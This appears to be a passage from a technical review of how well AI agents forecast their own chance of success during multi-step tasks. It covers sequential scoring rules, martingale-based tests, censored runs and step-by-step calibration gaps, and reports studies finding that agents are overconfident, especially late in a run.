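### The sequential Brier score and value functions

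Francis-Meretzki and colleagues developed a similar score for robots. Their *sequential Brier score* is the mean squared error at one point in the run:

$$\mathrm{BS}_{\mathrm{seq}}(t)=\mathbb E\big[(c_t-Y)^2\big].$$

With squared error and fixed weights, the TPS is a weighted average of these scores. The sequential version keeps them separate, so it shows when in the run a forecast becomes useful.

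Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also connect the score to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A *value function* gives the total reward an agent can expect from its current situation. If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, the expected reward is the chance of success, $q_t$. The forecast with the lowest sequential Brier score is therefore the value function, and any method for learning value functions can also train a forecaster.

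One such method, *temporal-difference learning*, compares each forecast with the next one, and only the last with the final outcome. Ordinary training compares every forecast with the outcome, which depends partly on luck. Temporal-difference learning passes information about the outcome backwards through the run, but it also passes back errors in later forecasts.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on simulated and real robots, using models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They tested each forecaster on tasks it hadn't seen, over 21 splits of the tasks. When the forecaster used only the robot's action probabilities, temporal-difference training improved the Brier score in all five settings. The largest improvement was from 0.344 to 0.192, on a real WidowX robot arm. When the forecaster was a recurrent network that used the model's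 internal activations, temporal-difference training helped in five of six settings.

A better Brier score didn't always mean a better ranking. In one simulated setting, the activation-based forecaster's Brier score improved from 0.255 to 0.218 while its AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.65. Some of the improved scores are also only slightly better than that of a constant forecast. In the data for another real robot, the Franka arm, exactly half the runs of each task succeeded, so a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. The forecaster based on action probabilities scored 0.228 there after temporal-difference training.

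### Testing the updates themselves

Temporal-difference learning works because a correct forecast equals, on average, the forecast that follows it. Before the flight search, the chance of a successful booking was 0.6. Afterwards it was 0.8 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, which also averages 0.6. In general,

$$\mathbb E[q_{t+1}\mid H_t]=q_t .$$

A sequence with this property is called a *martingale*. An agent that can tell its forecast is about to rise should already have raised it, so the direction of a correct update is unpredictable.

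Economists used this idea to test forecasts long before language models existed. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) describes William Nordhaus's definition of *weak efficiency* for repeated forecasts of one event, which requires that updates average zero and be uncorrelated with earlier updates. Nordhaus also discussed forecasters who smooth their updates because they are reluctant to change their minds. For example, if new evidence justifies a fall from 0.8 to 0.2, but an agent moves only half of the remaining distance each time, to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.275, each fall predicts another and the updates are correlated.

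Wilkinson and Ferro prove that a sequence of probability forecasts is calibrated exactly when the forecasts, followed by the outcome, form a martingale. Calibrated here means that each forecast matches the chance of the event given all the forecasts so far, so checking each step separately isn't enough. Their test treats each forecast $c_t$ as a prediction of the next one, $c_{t+1}$. For a yes-or-no event, the evaluator draws an artificial outcome that is 1 with probability $c_{t+1}$ and compares $c_t$ with it. If the forecasts are a martingale, these artificial outcomes are 1 as often as the earlier forecasts predicted.

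Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a simpler check. They measure movement by the squared change in the forecast and uncertainty by $c(1-c)$, which is greatest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. For any single update,

$$(c_{t+1}-c_t)^2-\big[c_t(1-c_t)-c_{t+1}(1-c_{t+1})\big]=(2c_t-1)(c_t-c_{t+1}).$$

If the forecasts are a martingale, the right-hand side averages zero, so expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. When the outcome, 0 or 1, is included as the last value in the sequence, no uncertainty is left at the end, so the average movement over whole runs must equal $c_1(1-c_1)$. For runs that start at 0.5, this is 0.25, no matter how many steps they have or when the information arrives.

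The booking forecast starts at 0.6, so its expected movement is 0.24. The search contributes $0.75\times0.2^2+0.25\times0.6^2=0.12$. If there is a flight, the forecast then moves from 0.8 to 1 or 0, which adds 0.16 on average. There is a flight three quarters of the time, so this step contributes the other 0.12.

Too much movement suggests overreaction, or confidence that later events keep contradicting. An agent that says 95% throughout should have an average movement of 0.0475, but if it succeeds only half the time, the average is 0.4525 because the forecast drops from 0.95 to 0 whenever it fails. Augenblick and Rabin show that even one run can be suspicious, since a correct forecast that starts at 0.5 has a total movement above about 2.07 less than 5% of the time. Reaching that total would take about 13 swings between 0.3 and 0.7. Very little movement in one run doesn't show that the forecast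 is wrong, because a correct forecast can rise towards 1 in tiny steps as long as nothing goes wrong.

### What the movement test misses

The factor $(2c_t-1)$ is zero at a forecast of 0.5, so the test can't detect errors in updating from that point. An agent could always move from 0.5 to 0.75 and that step would pass. The test is also weak when movements are very small. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using its usual statistical approximation only when total movement across the data is at least 3, or about 12 completed runs that start at 0.5.

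An uninformative forecast can also pass the test. A forecaster that gives the base rate at every step doesn't move until the outcome arrives, and then moves by exactly the right amount on average. Wilkinson and Ferro point out that a calibrated forecaster can use only part of the available information, as long as it keeps using what it used before. If an evaluator leaves out the final outcome, the test needs no labels, but even the agent that always forecasts 95% passes because its forecast never moves.

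Random variation in stated confidence is a particular problem on long runs because it adds movement at every update. Suppose each forecast contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise then adds $2\times0.05^2=0.005$ to the expected squared movement of each update. Over 50 steps this adds up to about 0.25, which doubles the expected movement of a run that starts at 0.5. Augenblick and Rabin argue that large random errors may be a fault worth detecting. This is reasonable if people will act on the noisy forecasts. If the purpose is to study how an agent responds to evidence, the noise must be removed first.

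*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) regresses the change in a model's belief on its initial belief. The slope should be zero, but it was mostly positive when models reasoned about future events, debatable opinions and reviews of academic papers. This means that the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On questions with known answers, a stronger tendency to do this was associated with worse Brier scores.

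Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found the opposite when five leading models chose laboratory experiments and received the results in batches: the models' beliefs moved too much, especially after the first results. Akke and colleagues also show that noise in the recorded beliefs makes even a rational agent appear to overreact. A belief recorded too high will probably be lower next time, which makes the regression slope negative. They corrected for this bias and still found overreaction. The bias can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, because it pushes slopes down.

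The tasks may explain the difference. In the first study the models mostly reasoned about the question, while in the second they received new data. An agent on a long task does both. In both studies, a separate model inferred the models' beliefs from their written reasoning, so neither result shows how an agent's own forecast of task success changes as it works.

People don't pass this test perfectly either. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than 3,000 forecasters of geopolitical events and found 20% more movement in their forecasts than the fall in uncertainty justified. In a large sports betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were close to equal.

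### Runs that stop before the outcome is known

All these scores require a final outcome, but a long run may reach its step budget before it has one. The event being forecast determines whether the outcome is then missing. If the event is "the agent succeeds within 30 steps", a run still unfinished after step 30 has failed and is labeled 0. If the event is "the agent would eventually succeed", the label is unknown and the run is *censored*.

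An evaluator can drop censored runs, count them as failures, or estimate how many would have succeeded. This choice matters in the HotpotQA experiment by Raghu and colleagues, where 458 of 2,000 runs reached the seven-step limit. Another 1,529 finished, and 13 ended because the software couldn't read the agent's output. Raghu and colleagues sampled 100 of the runs that reached the limit and continued each up to ten times. In the 87 with enough usable continuations, the average chance of success was 24% (95% interval 15% to 33%). About two thirds never succeeded, but 23% succeeded more than half the time.

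If the evaluator excludes the 13 unreadable runs, the success rate is 58% when censored runs are dropped and 45% when they count as failures. Applying the 24% success estimate to all 458 censored runs gives about 50%. The treatment of censored runs could therefore by itself make a forecaster whose average forecast is correct look overconfident or underconfident.

The exact version of the TPS uses the chance of success at the stopping point, $q_Z$. For each forecast in a censored run, it replaces the usual loss with

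$$q_Z\,\ell(c_t,1)+(1-q_Z)\,\ell(c_t,0).$$

This score is the average loss the forecast would have received if the run had been continued many times from where it stopped. It remains proper for every forecast made before the stop under two assumptions. The first is that, for a given task, the time of the stop is unrelated to when the outcome would have become clear. The second is that, given the prefix, the fact that the run stopped provides no further information about the outcome. Stopping at a fixed step budget satisfies these assumptions. Stopping because the output is unreadable does not, since unreadable output may be a sign that the agent is struggling. A monitor that stops runs because of low confidence also violates them.

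Counting censored runs as failures amounts to setting $q_Z$ to zero. Raghu and colleagues prove that the best forecast is then the chance of finishing within the budget and succeeding. If any stopped run could have recovered, this is lower than the chance of eventual success, so the score favours low forecasts over high ones. In the HotpotQA sample, the recalibrated forecasts had a log loss of 0.469 under this approach, compared with an exact score of 0.574. The raw, overconfident forecasts had a log loss of 1.925 instead of 1.287.

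The same effect explains the results on WebShop, a simulated online shop with a limit of 30 steps. Of 500 runs, 163 finished and 145 were censored because they reached the limit. Raghu and colleagues excluded the other 192, which ended with unreadable output, because they violate the assumptions. The finished runs took about 10 steps on average, yet the agent's mean confidence was nearly the same in finished and censored runs. Recalibrated confidence had a log loss of 0.816 without the censored runs and 0.657 with them included as failures, a difference of 0.159 (95% interval 0.133 to 0.188).

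This doesn't mean that the forecasts were better on the censored runs. The recalibrated forecasts averaged 0.38, and a constant forecast of 0.38 has a log loss of 0.48 on a run labelled a failure. The published averages imply almost exactly that loss for the censored runs. The constant base-rate forecast improved slightly more, by 0.162. A score based on token probabilities, which averaged 0.70 after recalibration, got worse by 2.07.

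The choice can also change which forecast scores better. With weights that halve at each step, the agent's confidence scored 0.008 better than the base rate on finished runs, but 0.003 worse when censored runs were counted as failures. Under the other three schedules it still scored better, but its advantage shrank by 21% to 34%. All these comparisons exclude the 192 unreadable runs, which outnumber the finished ones.

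If the agent will have the same step budget in real use, it is simplest to ask for the chance of success within that budget and tell the agent how many steps remain. Unfinished runs are then real failures. If the forecast is of eventual success, the most direct way to estimate $q_Z$ is to continue a sample of stopped runs, provided the software can restore their exact state. If it can't, an evaluator can train a separate model to estimate $q_Z$ from other prefixes whose outcomes are known. That model has to be independent of the forecaster under test, because otherwise the forecaster would be scored partly against its own estimates.

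## Checking calibration separately at each point of a run

A running forecast can be miscalibrated at every step and still look perfectly calibrated when an evaluator pools all its values. Suppose an agent attempts 100 flight bookings and states a 60% chance of success at step 1 of each. Fifty bookings succeed before step 5. At step 5 of the other 50, the agent again says 60%, but only 20 of them succeed. The success rate is therefore 70% for the step 1 forecasts and 40% for the step 5 forecasts, but 60% for all the forecasts pooled (90 of 150).

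At step 1, however, 70% of the bookings went on to succeed, so the 60% forecast was 10 points too low. At step 5 only 40% did, so it was 20 points too high. If an airline's staff took over only bookings with a stated chance of success below 50%, they would leave all 50 slow bookings to the agent, and 30 would fail.

### From a pooled error to a signed gap

Lin and colleagues call a running forecast calibrated only if it matches the success rate at each step separately, among the runs that reach that step. They also define a pooled measure, *trajectory-checkpoint ECE* (TC-ECE). The evaluator chooses checkpoints by a rule that doesn't depend on the forecasts, for example every step, and pairs each forecast with the final outcome of its run. TC-ECE is the ordinary ECE of these pairs. Let $y_j$ be the outcome of run $j$, $c_{j,t}$ its forecast at step $t$, and $w_{j,t}$ the weight of that checkpoint,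 with all weights adding up to 1. Then

$$\text{TC-ECE}=\sum_{m}\Bigl|\sum_{(j,t)\ \text{in bin}\ m} w_{j,t}\,(c_{j,t}-y_j)\Bigr| .$$

In the checkpoint-weighted form, every forecast has the same weight, so longer runs count for more. In the run-weighted form, every run has the same total weight, split equally among its checkpoints. The booking agent has a checkpoint-weighted error of 0 and a run-weighted error of 0.10, because the 50 quick bookings account for a third of the forecasts but half of the runs.

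The weighting matters most when failed runs last longer than successful ones. Hathidara tested an untrained agent that succeeded in 20.1% of its ALFWorld runs, but only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs. The agent's ECE was 0.277 over the first three steps and 0.419 over all steps. This increase of 14 points matches the drop from 20.1% to 5.7%, so the agent probably stated much the same confidence throughout, while failed runs made up more and more of the data.

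TC-ECE keeps more information than the trajectory ECE in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which scores only one number per run. But it still pools forecasts from different steps. Lin and colleagues therefore also calculate an ECE for each step and report the average and the largest of these. For the booking agent, the errors are 0.10 at step 1 and 0.20 at step 5. To show the direction as well, they calculate the signed gap at each step:

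$$g(t)=\text{mean forecast at step } t-\text{success rate of the runs that reach step } t .$$

Here the signed gap is −0.10 at step 1 and +0.20 at step 5. Evaluators need the ECE as well, because the signed gap can miss errors within a step. If an agent's stated confidence is 90% on half its runs and 10% on the rest, and half of each group succeeds, the signed gap is 0 but the ECE is 0.40.

### 954 forecasts on 300 questions

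Lin and colleagues applied these measures to their agent's forecasts on 300 HotpotQA questions. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, took at most six steps per question, and got 65.7% of the questions right. Most runs were short, and 201 took exactly three steps.

The pooled TC-ECE was 0.125 (95% interval 0.102 to 0.165), or 0.147 with each run weighted equally. The last column of the table below shows the gaps after a correction fitted to the pooled data.

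| Step | Runs reaching it | Mean forecast | Success rate | Signed gap | Signed gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49.0% | 65.7% | −0.166 | −0.072 |
| 2 | 299 | 63.4% | 65.9% | −0.025 | −0.027 |
| 3 | 256 | 84.2% | 68.0% | +0.163 | +0.014 |
| 4 | 55 | 62.4% | 34.5% | +0.278 | +0.263 |
| 5 | 29 | 55.9% | 27.6% | +0.283 | +0.316 |
| 6 | 15 | 45.3% | 13.3% | +0.320 | +0.414 |

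The agent was underconfident at the start and became steadily more overconfident. Over steps 1 and 2 the gap averaged −0.096 (−0.149 to −0.041), and over steps 4 to 6 it averaged +0.286 (0.144 to 0.415). The late gap was higher in all 5,000 samples that Lin and colleagues drew by resampling whole runs.

Across all 954 forecasts, the mean forecast was 63.9% and the success rate 62.6%, so the early and late errors almost cancel. They cancel less in TC-ECE, probably because most forecasts at step 1 were much lower than those at step 3 and so fell in different bins. An evaluator who saw only the 0.125 would know the error was sizeable, but not that it changed direction or was more than twice as large late in the run.

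Up to step 3, the gap changed because the agent grew more confident: its mean forecast rose from 49% to 84%, while the success rate hardly moved. After step 3, when most of the successful runs had ended, the success rate halved and the mean forecast fell by less. Over steps 4 to 6, a constant forecast of 65.7% would have been 36 points too high. The agent's forecasts on these slow runs averaged 29 points too high, so they were better than the constant forecast but still far above the success rate.

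The late figures come from few runs and depend on how unfinished runs are counted. Twelve of the 15 runs that reached step 6 never gave an answer. Lin and colleagues counted them as failures, although the agent was forecasting whether its final answer would be correct, not whether it would answer in time. Without these runs, 29 of the remaining 63 late forecasts come from successful runs. If the agent was about as confident on the unfinished runs as on the rest, leaving them out would shrink the late gap from 29 points to about 12.

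### Why pooled recalibration misses the late error

Lin and colleagues tried to correct the forecasts with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from stated confidence to success rate that never falls. They fitted the curve on each half of the runs and applied it to the other half. The pooled TC-ECE fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but the gaps at late steps remained, and at steps 5 and 6 they grew.

A single recalibration curve gives the same correction to a forecast of 50% whether it comes from step 1 or step 6. About 90% of the forecasts came from the first three steps, so the curve mainly fits those. It raises forecasts near 50% because they were usually too low at step 1. At step 6, the agent's mean forecast was 45%, already far above the success rate of 13%, and recalibration raised it to 55%.

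The result was even more extreme for Llama-3.1-8B on ALFWorld. The model's stated confidence tended to be higher at steps of failed runs than at steps of successful ones (AUROC 0.293). Isotonic regression can't reverse a ranking, so the best curve was nearly flat and changed every forecast to about 11%, the share of checkpoints that belonged to successful runs. This lowered the pooled TC-ECE from 0.650 to below 0.001. But the model succeeded in 31.7% of its runs, so the recalibrated forecast was about 21 points too low at step 1, which every run reaches.

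An evaluator could instead fit separate curves for early and late steps, or one curve that also depends on the step number. This would follow *multicalibration*, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) defines as calibration within many subgroups at once as well as overall. But late steps have little data. Only 55 HotpotQA runs lasted beyond step 3, and dividing the 15 forecasts at step 6 among ten confidence bins would leave one or two in each.

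### Grouping by the fraction of the run completed

Researchers often group forecasts by how much of the run is over. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), for example, collects them at 25%, 50% and 75% of each run. This grouping works for describing finished runs, but during a run nobody knows whether step 2 is halfway or near the beginning.

This grouping can also reverse the result. The HotpotQA agent was underconfident at step 1 but appears overconfident in the first quarter of the run. Step 1 of a three-step run is already a third of the way through, so the first quarter contains only the opening forecasts of the 55 runs that lasted four steps or more. Just 34.5% of those runs succeeded, and their opening forecasts were too high, even though the opening forecasts across all 300 runs were too low on average. A monitor can't tell at step 1 which runs will be long,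 so it would have to treat the forecasts as too low.

The fraction of a known step budget doesn't have this problem, because step 3 of a six-step budget is the 50% mark however long the run lasts. The late overconfidence doesn't depend on the choice of grouping. The 329 forecasts in the last quarter of the run were also overconfident, with a TC-ECE of 0.233.

### Comparing the worst step with a simulated calibrated forecaster

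The largest ECE at any single step was 0.289, or 2.3 times the pooled TC-ECE. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can produce a similar ratio by chance, so the ratio alone doesn't show that calibration depends on the step. If a forecaster correctly says 50% on 250 runs, the observed success rate will still miss 50% by about 2.5 points on average. With only ten runs, it will miss by about 12 points. ECE counts misses in either direction as errors, which biases it upward. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes this bias when bins contain few points. The largest ECE over several steps therefore tends to come from a step with few runs and a large chance error.

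Using fewer bins for the small groups may help. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that the number of bins that minimizes bias grows with the sample size, so ten bins may suit 300 runs but be too many for 55. Some bias would remain, so the evaluator still needs to know how large a ratio chance alone would produce.

Simulation can estimate how much calibration error a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show by chance. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes a general method of keeping the forecasts fixed, drawing artificial outcomes with the stated probabilities, calculating the calibration error, and repeating the last two steps many times. If few of the simulated errors are as large as the real one, the forecaster is probably miscalibrated. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) calls this method *consistency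 sampling*. It needs adapting for agents, because all forecasts in a run share one outcome, and drawing a separate outcome for each forecast would let the same run both succeed and fail.

Lin and colleagues simulated a forecaster that is calibrated at every step, with the same checkpoint pattern and bins as the real data. Over 20,000 simulations, the median ratio of the largest step error to the pooled error was 2.20, and 95% of the ratios lay between 1.13 and 5.02. The agent's ratio of 2.3 is therefore typical of such a forecaster. After recalibration, the largest step error was 0.260 and the pooled error was 0.028, a ratio of 9.3. This is well outside the simulated range, which shows that the recalibrated forecasts are miscalibrated at some steps.

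The ratio thus fails to detect the drift in the original forecasts, which the signed gaps show clearly. One reason is that Lin and colleagues took the largest error only over steps with at least 30 forecasts. This excluded steps 5 and 6, where the signed gaps were largest. That minimum makes sense for ECE, but a signed gap compares only two averages, and random errors are as likely to lower it as to raise it. With the 29 runs at step 5, its standard error is roughly 0.08, so a gap of 0.283 is unlikely to be due to chance. Evaluators can therefore report signed gaps for small groups if they also give the number of runs.

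### Late overconfidence in four experiments

Lin and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger commercial model from Google, using the same questions, prompts and step limit. They also collected forecasts in their ALFWorld experiments, which allowed up to 50 steps. In the table below, "early" and "late" mean steps 1 to 2 and 4 to 6 on HotpotQA, and steps 1 to 10 and 41 to 50 on ALFWorld. Brackets give 95% intervals.

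| Agent and task | Runs | Pooled TC-ECE | Early gap | Late gap | Late minus early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 300 | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 (0.144 to 0.415) | +0.381 (0.248 to 0.505) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 300 | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 (0.333 to 0.843) | +0.363 (0.084 to 0.597) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 512 | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 (0.362 to 0.480) | +0.536 (0.456 to 0.619) |
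| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 416 | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 (0.790 to 0.867) | +0.530 (0.463 to 0.600) |

All four agents were overconfident late in the run. At the start, both Qwen models were underconfident, while Gemini and Llama were already overconfident, though less so than later. Raising early forecasts to correct the Qwen models could therefore make calibration worse if the same correction were applied to Gemini or Llama.

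Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B (71.7% against 65.7%), but its pooled calibration error was about twice as large. Gemini's late gap is much less certain because it needed only 2.7 steps on average, which left 13 late forecasts, compared with 99 for Qwen. The late samples on ALFWorld are larger because failed runs usually continued to the end of the budget.

We should expect some late overconfidence from any forecaster who ignores the step number, because the slow runs that remain fail more often. But this can't explain most of Llama's error, which reached 83 points. A constant forecast equal to Llama's success rate of 31.7% could never be more than 32 points too high.

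*Last Step Matters* reports a change in the other direction for agents that search the web. Halfway through the run, their mean forecast was 77% and their success rate was 31%. By the end, the mean forecast had fallen to 65%, which reduced the overconfidence from 46 to 34 points. The two results are compatible because the studies group runs differently. *Last Step Matters* follows the same runs from beginning to end, so the success rate stays fixed and only the forecasts can change the gap. Lin and colleagues group by step, so the success rate falls as successful runs finish and drop out. In both studies, the agents were still heavily overconfident at the end.

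The evidence for long runs comes from mid-sized open models in one simulated household. Lin and colleagues tested the stronger commercial model only on runs of up to six steps. The models and sampling settings also differed between HotpotQA and ALFWorld, so the differences in results can't be attributed to the tasks alone.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude 5.5, on 100 simulated household tasks of intermediate length, with at most 15 rounds of decisions each. The models' predictions of which parts of a task they would complete became more accurate as the runs went on, but were generally still too optimistic at the end. Yang and colleagues divided each run's reports into thirds and gave every task equal weight within a third, so long runs didn't dominate the averages. Some runs were too short to supply all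 three thirds, so the early, middle and late figures don't cover quite the same tasks.

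## What agents say about their chances before, during and after a task

Household simulations and trivia questions differ from the work people give agents, so two groups of researchers asked for forecasts of success on real software problems. Both found strong overconfidence. The estimates fell during the run in one experiment, while in the other most agents' confidence stayed about the same or rose. The experiments differed in the models they used, whom they asked and how they worded the question.

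### One attempt, seen at three moments

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes about four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 27%. A separate copy of each model then estimated the chance of success. This assessor could read files and search the code but couldn't run tests.

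Before the attempt, the assessor saw only the task description and the original code. During the attempt, it saw the log of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the task description and the finished patch, already applied to the code. In another condition, it saw the same patch but had instructions to search for bugs before giving a number.

| Mean estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
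|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| At 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| At 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| At 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After, with a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Every average estimate is too high except Claude's at the 75% mark, which is 10 points too low. Faulty tests probably explain little of the overestimation. If Datacurve's estimated error rates for SWE-bench Pro apply to these agents, GPT-5.2-Codex solved about 39% of the tasks instead of 35%, still far below the average estimate of 73%. For estimates made before or after an attempt, the best Brier scores were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Always forecasting each agent's own success rate would have scored better, at 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

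Claude's average estimated chance of success rises from 17% with three quarters of the log to 61% with the finished patch. Both averages cover the same 100 attempts, 27% of which succeeded, so the rise must come from what the assessor read and was told to do. A log cut off at 75% shows unfinished work, and the mid-run assessor was told to look for signs of confusion, while a finished patch looks complete whether or not it works.

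Agents' doubts during a run were almost no help in predicting whether it would succeed. Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but average confidence in successful and failed runs stayed within 5 points of each other. For Claude, it fell slightly more on successful runs (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points), so a monitor that stopped runs after a steep fall would have stopped a slightly larger share of the successful runs.

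### Does seeing the patch help?

The AUROCs don't show that an assessor judges a finished patch better than a task nobody has started. Brackets give the 95% intervals that Kaddour and colleagues report.

| Agent | Before | After | After, with a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) |
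| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

All three models ranked the attempts slightly better before seeing any solution. None of the differences is statistically significant, but Kaddour and colleagues find the consistent direction suggestive. It is weak evidence, because even if timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would all favour asking earlier one time in eight, and these comparisons weren't independent because the models attempted the same tasks. The intervals are more useful, because they make an AUROC much above 0.70 after the ordinary review unlikely for GPT and Claude.

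Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the assessor from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the attempt, the assessor estimated a 45% chance of success and warned that the exact name of an internal setting would be hard to get right. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

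The instruction to search for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points, at about twice the cost ($0.52 per assessment instead of $0.23). But lowering every estimate by the same amount also improves an overconfident agent's calibration, without helping to tell good patches from bad ones. GPT seems to have done only this, since its estimates fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures. Applying Platt scaling to GPT's ordinary estimates gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search.

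The other two models may have found real faults, since their estimates fell more on failures than on successes. Gemini's fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. On a task in the OpenLibrary catalogue, the ordinary assessor gave a one-line patch an 85% chance. The bug-hunting assessor found that a later function would still leave out the new field, gave the patch 25%, and was right. However, 100 tasks are too few to establish the pattern (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

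Overconfidence could also come from a model favouring its own work, so Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, which is reasonable given GPT's higher success rate, and both overestimated the chances of both sets of patches.

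### A forecast after every tool call

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked agents to estimate their own chances of success as they worked. They ran 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 70 tool calls per task. After each call, they told the agent how many calls it had used and asked how likely it was to fix the issue with those remaining. The agent gave a final estimate when it submitted its work. The ten model configurations were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning, and five from the Claude family, including Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5.

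Runs end at different times, so Barkan and colleagues carried an agent's last forecast forward to all later steps. This keeps the success rate the same at every step, which means that, unlike on HotpotQA and ALFWorld, overconfidence can grow only if the forecasts change.

All ten configurations were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose over the first steps because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve. It later fell below its starting value as they slowly gained confidence on the tasks they failed too. An evaluator who recorded only the first and last forecasts would have missed the point at which the Sonnet models' forecasts best distinguished successes from failures.

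Four of the ten configurations (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning) ranked tasks significantly better after submitting than after their first tool call. Several Sonnet models also recovered much of their lost AUROC when they reflected on the submitted answer. These results come from five times as many tasks as Kaddour and colleagues used, and they give good reason to doubt that less information generally leads to better ranking.

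Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before acting, did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse, on both overconfidence and AUROC, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to forecast better. The test covered only moderate reasoning settings, such as a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens for the Claude models. In a simpler test on 1,140 short Python problems, which the models did without reasoning, overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models but showed no trend in the GPT or Llama families.

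### The wording, the role and the material

Estimates fell in one experiment and mostly didn't in the other, but the experiments differed in too many ways to conclude that working on a task makes an agent more confident and reading about it makes it less confident. Barkan and colleagues' instructions stressed good calibration and warned that some tasks might be impossible. Kaddour and colleagues gave their assessors a checklist of possible problems. The models and benchmarks also differed.

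The gap between an agent and a model reading its log may also be smaller than it seems. A language model has no memory beyond its input text, so a fresh copy that received the agent's complete input, including any hidden reasoning, and the same question would give the same range of answers. A copy reading the log would differ only if the log left something out or if its instructions said that it was reviewing someone else's work. To measure these effects, researchers would have to change one of them at a time and keep the question and the rest of the prefix fixed.

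*Last Step Matters* compares three ways of getting confidence estimates for agents that search the web: a field in the tool call, text written just before the call, and a separate model call that reads the trajectory so far. All three gave the same broad trend, so the trend doesn't depend on whether the question interrupts the run. The three questions weren't identical, though, as one was about whether the current step would yield useful information.

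Studies of models that aren't acting as agents suggest that stated confidence can respond to the wrong things. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that cues about attitude in the prompt raise stated confidence and weaken its link with the model's token probabilities. Instructing the model to make the two match had no significant effect. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) finds that when models reasoning about images expressed doubt in their own reasoning, their confidence didn't consistently fall. In one case, a model corrected itself repeatedly, reached a wrong answer and stated a confidence of 9 out of 10. If agents behave the same way, a forecast may stay stable just because the agent's confidence hardly depends on its work.

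Even the treatment of missing answers can affect the result. Hathidara records a missing or unreadable confidence as 0.5, which makes an agent that doesn't answer look moderately uncertain. Reporting how many answers were missing is safer.

### How asking can change the run

Once an agent writes a forecast such as "30%", the number stays in its input for the rest of the run and might lead it to check its work more carefully, or to give up. Barkan and colleagues also told their agents that the evaluation was about the accuracy of the forecasts and that success on the task was secondary. Their success rates and forecasts therefore describe agents under those instructions, which may behave differently from agents that are only asked to do the task.

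*Nudgeability* (2026) inserted a sentence of confidence or doubt into a model's reasoning, then recorded whether the model answered alone or delegated the problem to a tool. Across 18 pairings of open models and tasks, the delegation rate was a median of 20.6 percentage points higher after doubt than after confidence. The model changed its behaviour on the right problems only 42% of the time, 2 points more than random selection would give. A numerical forecast also leaves a judgement about the model's ability in its input, though it isn't the same as a sentence of doubt.

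The only direct figures on agents' success come from *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026). Average success over five benchmarks and five models was 28.6% with the simplest request for uncertainty, 27.8% with a more detailed method and 27.0% with the most elaborate one. All three methods asked about uncertainty, so the comparison doesn't show how the agents would have done without being asked.

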